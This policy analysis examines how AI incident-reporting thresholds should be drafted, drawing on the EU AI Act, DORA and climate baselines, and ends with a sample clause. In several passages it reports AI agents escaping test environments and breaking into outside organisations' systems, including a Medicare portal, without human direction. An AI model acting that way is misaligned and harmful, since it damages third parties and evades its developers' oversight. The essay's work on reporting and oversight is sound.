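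Lawyers also dispute whether the incident was serious enough. Fischer and Presta think Article 3(49) arguably does not cover it, because it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no breach of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, hold that it was reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The Commission's guidelines partly support them by treating cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but are not binding.

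The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, probably offers the strongest basis for a duty to report. Its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face case better than Article 3(49) does. But a company that has not signed the Code could rely on the statute's narrower definition.

OpenAI's other decisions show that the definition does little to settle which incidents the company reports. It filed a report about the German wiki, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, checked the case against each part of Article 3(49) and found no obvious match. Yet according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems" after a public library of software packages. Hennis suggests that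 reading the law narrowly in the wiki case would have looked bad for OpenAI, which had just promised to disclose more. If he is right, public attention influenced the decision to report the wiki incident at least as much as the threshold did.

### The definitions side by side

The table applies each definition to the break-ins and to two of Gomez and colleagues' cases. A worst-so-far rule needs a measure of harm. Deaths would not work here because there were none, so the last column uses the number of outside organisations that AI agents entered without human direction. It takes the cases in the order they became public.

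| Incident | EU, Article 3(49) | California's SB 53 | OpenAI's "severe harm" | Worst so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage using Claude | Unclear | No known injury | No | Not counted, because people directed it |
| Sexualised images from Grok | Plausibly, as a large-scale breach of rights | No | No | Not counted, because it was not a break-in |
| OpenAI at Hugging Face | Disputed | No, according to state officials | No | Yes, as the first |
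| Anthropic, three organisations | Disputed | Probably not | No | Yes if one event, no if three |
| Meta, one company | Disputed | Probably not | No | No |
| OpenAI on the German wiki | Doubtful, though OpenAI filed a report | Probably not | No | Not clearly a break-in |
| Google, three companies | Disputed | Probably not | No | Depends on how Anthropic's cases count |
| OpenAI at the Medicare portal | Disputed | Probably not | No | No |

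OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives the clearest answers, but it gives the same answer for every incident. Its threshold is so high that a break-in at one company counts the same as no incident at all. This is acceptable in a definition meant for deciding which capabilities to guard against, but it would be a serious flaw if a legislator copied the definition into a reporting law.

The EU column is the most uncertain. Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-in has clearly met the American states' definition, whereas in Europe informed lawyers reach opposite answers on the same facts. One benefit of this uncertainty is that OpenAI reported two cases it might otherwise not have disclosed. A company under less scrutiny might use the same uncertainty to justify not reporting.

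### Would a worst-so-far rule have caught the later cases?

A worst-so-far rule always counts the first case of its kind, so it would have flagged the Hugging Face intrusion, which The Next Web called the first documented case of an autonomous agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems.

Which break-ins set records depends on how officials count them. If each company's disclosure is one event, Hugging Face (1 organisation affected) and Anthropic (3) set records, while Meta (1), Google (3) and the Medicare portal (1) do not. If Anthropic's three organisations are three separate events, none of them beats Hugging Face, and Google sets the second record instead. If every organisation is a separate event, there are nine events of equal size and only the first is a record. The rule misses three of the five disclosures under either of the first two methods, and eight of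 the nine break-ins under the last.

The order of incidents is also uncertain. After the Hugging Face disclosure, developers found similar incidents that they had missed or kept private, as Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. Some may have happened earlier, so officials who ranked incidents by the date they occurred might have had to stop counting the Hugging Face case as the first.

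The later incidents were also informative because they were similar. In July, the intrusion could have been explained by carelessness at one company. By late September, four developers had reported much the same thing, and the affected systems included a government agency's portal. Those reports are far better evidence of a common problem with how the industry tests its models, and a regulator that stopped looking after the first record would have missed them.

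In fairness to the rule, one prominent warning can lead people to look for more incidents, and the alarm over Hugging Face prompted much of the searching that uncovered the other cases. But the companies searched voluntarily, and Google went public only when a newspaper contacted it.

A fixed rule covering any unauthorised entry into an outside organisation's systems would have caught all five cases. Officials could have applied it on the day each developer confirmed the facts, without estimating losses or deciding which case was worse. Gomez and colleagues' framework would probably have escalated the cases too, since loss of the developer's control is one of its conditions for immediate escalation. This is uncertain, though, because the researchers classed the agent that attacked a programmer as a case of lost control and still gave it only an alert.

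### Near misses and the number of reports

In September, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposed that mandatory reporting include near misses. It should also cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use, which would close the gap Küsters identified. The brief also proposed independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must keep, and a requirement that developers fix the failures investigators find. It recommended testing "safe harbour" arrangements, which give companies some legal protection when they report early and candidly.

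The idea has precedents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes near misses in its working definition of an incident. Aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame. Hennis points out that the EU's Code of Practice already mentions them three times, though the AI Act never does. Under the Code, near misses can lead a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model, but the company does not have to report each one to the AI Office.

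One objection is that the regulator would receive more reports than it could handle, because near misses are likely to far outnumber incidents that cause harm. For example, if a firewall stops an agent from leaving its test environment, the attempt would count as a near harm under the AI Incident Database's rule. An agent might make hundreds of such attempts in one test.

How serious the objection is depends on what the regulator does with each report. Suppose 20,000 arrive in a year and an official works 1,600 hours. Reading each report for half an hour would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. Investigating each one for 80 hours would take 1.6 million hours, or 1,000 staff. If the reports came from 50 underlying faults and the office investigated each fault once, it would need only two or three people for the investigations. A small office could therefore receive near-miss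 reports without investigating every one, provided that somebody could reliably tell which reports came from the same fault. Matias and Zhang warn that no standards for AI incident reports exist yet, which would make that sorting difficult.

Arnold and Llerena suggest other ways to keep the work manageable. Companies could send a brief notice at once and a full account later, or report less urgent events periodically and in aggregate. Less burdensome duties would apply more broadly, with a short form required for many kinds of event and a demanding investigation for only a few.

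An incident cannot be reported if nobody notices it. According to Küsters, OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents' activity before the Hugging Face break-in, and staff discovered it about two months later through an unrelated outage. Developers, who know the most about near misses, also have the least reason to report them. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and that the state should reduce the burden of filing reports. They add that developers often cannot see what goes wrong with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the businesses that deploy these models should also have to report incidents.

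Arnold and Llerena also accept that a reporting threshold may need to rise. They argue that some types of event will matter less once people thoroughly understand them and have accounted for them, and that regulators should have a limited power to change the rules accordingly. As with a worst-so-far rule, familiar events would eventually stop counting. But under their proposal an official has to decide that the event is understood, whereas a worst-so-far rule drops the second break-in automatically, even if nobody has explained the first. In October, three months after the Hugging Face disclosure, the AI Office was still asking OpenAI for an adequate account of it.

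## Writing a threshold and rules for changing it

Most of the problems in those cases come from choices that drafters made, or never made, when writing the definition. Drafters do best to start with the threshold's purpose, because it affects every later choice.

### What the threshold is for

Crossing a threshold can trigger a report, an investigation or a shutdown, and these cost different amounts when they prove unnecessary. Suppose a short report costs €500 to write and read, and an overlooked fault causes €1 million of harm on average. Reporting then pays for itself if at least one report in 2,000 leads somebody to fix such a fault. An investigation that costs €100,000 must lead to such a fix at least one time in ten. Reporting and investigation should therefore have separate thresholds, with reporting starting at a much lower level of harm. The decision to shut a system down depends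 more on the harm it is about to do than on the harm it has done, so a count of past deaths is only a rough guide.

A threshold has probably lost its purpose when officials argue about whether an incident is "serious" because they have no time to investigate it.

### What to count

Every unit of harm leaves something out, and each tends to fail in a recognisable way.

| Unit | In its favour | Sign that it is failing |
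| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | Easy to count and to compare across years | Huge frauds and privacy breaches never qualify |
| Hospital admissions | Cover grave harm short of death | Companies report none, because they never learn of them |
| Money | Puts different kinds of damage on one scale | Nearly all the cases come from rich countries |
| People affected | Suits harm spread over many users | Trivial faults at large companies fill the list |
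| A listed type of event, such as a break-in | A company can check it the same day | New kinds of harm appear that nobody listed |

Deaths and listed events work well together, because each covers cases that the other misses. DORA, the EU's law for financial firms, already includes a listed event. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets the law's detailed thresholds, counts a break-in to a firm's critical systems as a major incident if it may lead to a loss of data, even if nobody yet knows what the intruder did. The rule covers only "malicious" access, however. A drafter who borrows it for AI should leave that word out, because it could exclude cases like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which nobody at OpenAI had intended.

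### One event or a running total

A threshold for single events provides a date from which to count a deadline, but it misses repeated small incidents with the same cause that each fall just below it. A threshold on the yearly total would catch those, but as AI use grows, the total may eventually stay above any fixed figure, and officials would then learn nothing new from knowing that the threshold had been exceeded.

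Under DORA, incidents that are too small to count individually count together as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, happen at least twice within six months and jointly meet the criteria. Most firms must check for such groups every month. Suppose a faulty update locks out 40,000 of a bank's 2 million clients in March, another 40,000 in April and another 40,000 in May. Each lockout is below DORA's limit of 100,000 clients, but the three together exceed it.

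The rule groups incidents only within one firm, so if a shared supplier fails, every firm that meets the threshold has to report it. A single failure can produce dozens of major incidents this way, according to the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) from the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's three financial regulators. Under certain conditions, the supplier may file one combined report for all the firms. AI incidents are likely to follow the same pattern, so an AI rule should group incidents by cause across all of a developer's customers and have the developer file a single report.

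### Choosing the minimum

Past AI incidents are a poor guide to the minimum, because there have been few fatal ones and the next may be far larger. British financial regulation offers a way to choose a number without them. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, sets out the method in *Operational resilience impact tolerances for important business services*. Each firm must set an *impact tolerance* for every important service, which is the longest disruption that is tolerable. The firm must assume that the service has failed, regardless of the cause or likelihood, and work out when the failure would start to endanger the firm itself, its policyholders or the country's financial stability. If the danger would begin after five days, the tolerance must fall within that time, even if the service has never failed.

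An AI regulator could ask how many deaths from one cause would require a public explanation, even if nothing like it had happened before. The answer would not depend on the worst accident so far. But the British method ignores how often disruptions happen. With a tolerance of 24 hours, a service could fail for 23 hours every week, or nearly 14 per cent of the year, without exceeding it.

The minimum also has to work for companies of very different sizes, and DORA handles this by using both a percentage and an absolute number. An incident meets the client threshold if it affects more than 10 per cent of the clients who use a service, or more than 100,000 of them. At a firm with 5,000 clients, the percentage sets the limit at 500. Once a service has more than a million clients, the absolute number is lower. A rule for AI needs the absolute number even more, because 10 per cent of ChatGPT's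 800 million weekly users in October 2025 was 80 million people.

A minimum is too high if years pass without a qualifying incident while near misses accumulate. It may be too low if officials close most cases without learning anything. DORA's first year is hard to judge by this standard. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, and two-thirds of them caused little or no disruption to clients and transactions. The European Supervisory Authorities attribute the limited disruption to fast detection and containment, but the thresholds may also be low enough to include trivial failures. To find out, supervisors would have to check whether these low-disruption incidents revealed faults that could have done real damage.

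One of DORA's criteria depends on public attention. An incident has a "reputational impact" if, for example, the media have reported it. About 16 per cent of the 2025 incidents met this criterion. If journalists lose interest in AI failures, a threshold of this kind will rise without anyone deciding to raise it.

### Keeping two baselines

A drafter who also wants a comparison with the past can use a moving baseline alongside a fixed one. The World Meteorological Organization recommends this in its guidelines on climate normals, which are averages of past weather (WMO, 2017). People use these averages to predict the weather in the near future and as a stable benchmark for measuring long-term change. Although one average could serve both purposes in a stable climate, in a warming climate an average over a recent period predicts better but makes an unstable benchmark.

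Meteorologists use both a moving and a fixed baseline. The rolling 30-year normal now covers 1991 to 2020, while the World Meteorological Organization has kept 1961 to 1990 as the reference for long-term change. Meteorologists settled on 30 years largely because they had only 30 years of data to summarise when they first recommended it, but an arbitrary choice can still work if everybody sticks to it.

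Suppose there are 20 AI-related deaths in 2027, 60 in 2029, 70 in 2030, 80 in 2031 and 50 in 2032. The 2032 figure is below the average of 70 for the previous three years, which an office planning its staffing would want to know, but it is 150 per cent above the 2027 figure.

Keeping two baselines can cause confusion if both use the same name, as oceanographers have found with marine heatwaves. A marine heatwave is a period of unusually warm sea, and researchers often set the threshold at the 90th percentile of temperatures for the place and season. Measured against a fixed past period, the Gulf of Maine was in a heatwave for more than 80 per cent of 2021. Amaya, Jacox and colleagues (2023), in *Marine heatwaves need clear definitions so coastal communities can adapt*, argue that such figures can mislead fishery managers, who might prepare for repeated sudden shocks when the sea is mostly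 warming steadily. Fishers can wait out a brief heatwave, but they may need new fishing grounds or different species if the warming lasts.

Amaya and colleagues would therefore reserve "marine heatwave" for water that is hot relative to a moving baseline, and use "total heat exposure" for the combined effect of heatwaves and long-term warming. They also worry that the public might become desensitised if the sea is "extremely" warm all the time, but they offer no evidence that this happens. *Marine heatwaves definition duel heats up*, a published reply, defends the fixed baseline because it reflects the growing damage to marine life. It argues that a moving baseline could give the false impression that extremes and their effects will hardly change.

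Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues argue in *Baseline matters* that the choice of baseline should depend on how fast the affected species or people can adapt. A fixed baseline suits animals with long generations, while a moving one suits those that adapt within a few years. When the speed of adaptation is uncertain, they suggest giving decision-makers figures from several baselines.

By that reasoning, a threshold for deaths should be fixed, because adaptation doesn't make a death less harmful. A moving baseline makes more sense for attempted bank fraud, because a bank can hire more fraud staff when attempts increase. A drafter can also borrow Amaya and colleagues' idea of using separate terms. A law could call an incident "serious" if it exceeds the fixed minimum and "unusual" if it stands out from recent years.

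### Adding levels above the old maximum

A fixed scale can have too few levels to distinguish severe conditions from much worse ones. NOAA Coral Reef Watch, an American monitoring programme, warns reef managers when heat threatens to bleach corals. It measures accumulated heat in degree heating weeks, so four weeks at 2°C above the usual summer maximum add up to 8. Bleaching Alert Level 1 used to begin at 4, and Level 2, the highest, began at 8 and had no upper limit. *NOAA Coral Reef Watch extends alert scale following extreme coral heat stress* reports that large parts of the Pacific and Atlantic were at Level 2 in October 2023. The alerts did not distinguish reefs just above 8 from those far above it.

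That December the programme added Levels 3, 4 and 5. Level 2 now covers 8 to 12, and Level 3, at which several species of coral die, covers 12 to 16 (Manzello, 2024, *The 4th Global Coral Bleaching Event (GBE4)*). The programme didn't raise the starting point of any existing level, so a reef hot enough for Level 2 before the change would still be at Level 2 or higher.

The description of Level 2 became milder, however. It used to warn of severe bleaching and significant mortality, and now refers to the death of heat-sensitive corals. A manager might also take Level 2 of 5 less seriously than Level 2 of 2, so NOAA Coral Reef Watch tells managers that any action they would have taken at the old Level 2 still applies.

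People designing an AI harm scale can avoid much of this by defining levels far above anything yet seen, as the UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre did for cyberattacks. If they still run out of levels, they should add new ones at the top and restate in writing the duties that apply at the lower ones.

### Watching for abnormal change

Standing harm is harder to place on a scale. Gomez and colleagues instead propose watching for abnormal changes in its rate, which they call *tolerance-based monitoring*. They point to financial firms that compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. They also cite the Bank of England's impact tolerances, but these are a looser precedent because they set a limit for a single disruption, regardless of how often disruptions occur. One of DORA's tests is closer because it compares the number of transactions an incident affects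 with the firm's own daily average, using a threshold of 10 per cent.

The proposal's first step is to agree on categories of harm. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Anthropic's researchers examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", roughly the potential to distort a user's beliefs or choices. They found severe potential in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions, and a rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The two companies' categories overlap but differ, so nobody can sensibly compare or add their figures.

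Companies would then have to measure these harms continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots. Finally, regulators would decide which changes trigger a duty, such as a sudden spike or a sustained rise. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) lists the acceptable baselines and the size of the triggering change as still undefined.

Abnormal changes are hard to detect when there are few reports. If a harm produces an average of 100 independent reports a month, the monthly count has a standard deviation of about 10. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 130 reports, a rise of 30 per cent. With an average of 4 reports, the standard deviation is 2, and the same alarm goes off only at 10 reports, a rise of 150 per cent. Gomez and colleagues accept that too few AI incidents have been recorded so far for reliable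 baselines, and that developers will probably have to pool their data.

A more serious weakness is that the baseline includes whatever harm already exists when monitoring begins. Suppose chatbots are making 12,000 people a week seriously ill at the start, and the alarm goes off at 25 per cent above that level, or 15,000. If the figure stays at 12,000, the alarm will never go off. A rolling baseline also rises with slow growth in harm. If harm rises by 1 per cent a month, it stays only about 7 per cent above the average of the previous 12 months, so the alarm never goes off, even though harm grows by 82 per cent in five years. If the baseline were fixed at its starting level, the alarm would go off in the 23rd month.

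A regulator can reduce this problem by adding a fixed ceiling and deciding publicly at the outset whether the starting level is acceptable or has to come down. Gomez and colleagues warn that developers will otherwise set their own baselines. The company that causes the most harm at the start would then have the highest limit.

### Who may raise the level

The officials who handle reports know the threshold best, but they have an interest in raising it, because they would then have fewer incidents to handle. Legislators don't have that interest, but they may take years to act. One compromise is to let the officials lower the threshold quickly but allow only an independent board to raise it. The officials also should not be able to waive the threshold case by case, as NASA's booster manager did with a launch constraint before the Challenger accident.

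The board also needs rules about what evidence justifies raising the threshold. A flood of reports is a reason to hire staff or group the reports better, not to raise the threshold. The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that raising it is safe, for the reasons Feynman gave. Investigating a random sample of incidents between the old level and the proposed one would provide better evidence. If investigators examined 60 of them and found no fault that could have caused something much worse, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of these incidents contain such a fault.

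The WMO recommends that meteorologists always state which climate normal they are using and publish an explanatory note when it changes. A regulator that raises its threshold for serious incidents should publish several past years' counts under both the old threshold and the new one. Otherwise, a fall from 40 serious incidents to 15 caused by the higher threshold could look like an improvement in safety. The rules for changing the threshold have failed if it rises every time the number of reports does.

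### A sample clause

The clause below puts these choices together for a national incident office. The figures of 10 deaths and $10 million are placeholders.

1. A company that develops or operates an AI system must send the Office a one-page notice within 72 hours of learning that the system may have contributed to a death, or to damage at the level in paragraph 3.
2. The company must also send a notice if the system entered another organisation's computers without permission, or if only luck or outside intervention prevented harm at the level in paragraph 3. The Office may investigate any notice.
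3. An incident is serious if an AI system contributed to at least 10 deaths, or to at least $10 million of damage at January 2027 prices. The company must send a full report within 30 days. The Office must investigate every serious incident or, if there are too many, a random sample whose size it publishes.
4. If an incident kills more people than any earlier incident notified under this clause, the Office must declare a record and investigate. Within 90 days it must publish an assessment of whether emergency services could cope with an incident ten times as large. A record does not change the level in paragraph 3.
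5. Incidents with the same apparent cause count as one if they happen within 12 months, whichever companies or customers they involve.
6. Every January the Office adjusts the money figure in line with consumer prices. It does not adjust the number of deaths.
7. Apart from that adjustment, only the Board may raise the level in paragraph 3. It must publish its decision, its evidence, and the number of incidents and deaths in the previous five years that would have fallen below the new level. Neither a record nor an increase in reports is a sufficient reason. The Office may lower the level at any time by a published decision.

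The Office declares records because a company cannot know the death toll of every other company's incidents. The Office's list starts empty, so the first fatal incident always sets a record. If the list began with the 346 deaths in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, there might be no new record for decades. Paragraph 4 uses a factor of ten because, with the heavy tails common in disasters, the next record has roughly a one in ten chance of being at least ten times the previous one.

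Paragraph 5 also covers some ongoing harm. A product that kills one person a week would meet the definition of serious in the tenth week. The clause does not cover distress or other nonfatal harm that costs little money. Such harm would need separate monitoring.

### Running the clause on ten incidents

The ten imaginary incidents from earlier killed 3, 5, 2, 8, 7, 6, 40, 12, 30 and 35 people. Under the clause, all ten lead to a notice. The minimum of 10 deaths and the record alarm each flag four incidents for investigation. They overlap only on the incident with 40 deaths, so together they flag seven. The three they miss killed 15 of the 148 people who died. If the incidents with 7 and 6 deaths had the same cause and happened within a year of each other, they would count as one incident with 13 deaths, and only the incident with 2 deaths would go without an investigation.

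This order of incidents makes the record alarm look more useful than a typical order would. The two rules together would flag an average of only 4.8 incidents across all possible orders, because once an incident has reached 10 deaths, every later record exceeds the minimum anyway. If one incident in ten reaches the minimum, and the danger doesn't change, the record alarm adds an average of about 2.3 investigations (the natural logarithm of 10) over the Office's entire existence. If one in 100 does, it adds about 4.6. Once an incident has reached the minimum, the record alarm's only extra effect is to make the Office review its emergency plans.

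The Office could keep separate lists for cars, medicine, chatbots and so on. This would make the alarm useful for longer, but it would also produce many more alarms. A single list of 100 incidents has about 5 records on average, while ten lists of ten incidents have about 29 in total, many of them for small incidents.

The series contains no near misses, but the 2026 break-ins can stand in for them. All five incidents that companies disclosed in the previous section, counting OpenAI's two separately, would have required a notice under paragraph 2. None would have obliged the Office to investigate, since nobody died and no known damage came close to $10 million. A stricter rule could require an investigation after the third similar notice, which would have come by August.

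### What the extra reports cost

Most of the extra work comes from the notices, which cover every death and near miss; the record alarm adds little. DORA reduces this kind of work by requiring information in stages. A firm sends a first notification with limited details within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It then has another 72 hours for an intermediate report and a month after that for the final one. By early February 2026, supervisors still had no final report for about 15 per cent of the major incidents that firms had notified in 2025. They knew about those incidents only because DORA also requires earlier reports.

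The number of reports has been manageable for most firms. In 2025, firms averaged 0.18 major incidents each, or one every five or six years, though banks averaged 0.57. Unclear criteria can add needless reports, so an AI rule should come with worked examples. One firm applied the criteria differently from others for much of the year, which inflated the count for its whole sector.

Suppose a notice takes an AI company two hours to prepare and a full report takes 100. If 1,000 incidents a year require a notice and 50 of them are serious enough to require a full report, companies spend 2,000 hours on notices and 5,000 on full reports. Full reports on all 1,000 would take 100,000 hours.

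The Office's work will still grow if serious incidents become more common. If they rise from 30 a year to 300, the Office may no longer be able to investigate each one, and paragraph 3 then allows it to investigate a random sample. Suppose it investigates 60 of the 300 and finds the same fault in 12. About 60 of all 300 incidents probably involve that fault, give or take 30. The Office can plan its work around that estimate. The count of 300 can still be compared with the 30 of earlier years because the minimum has not changed.
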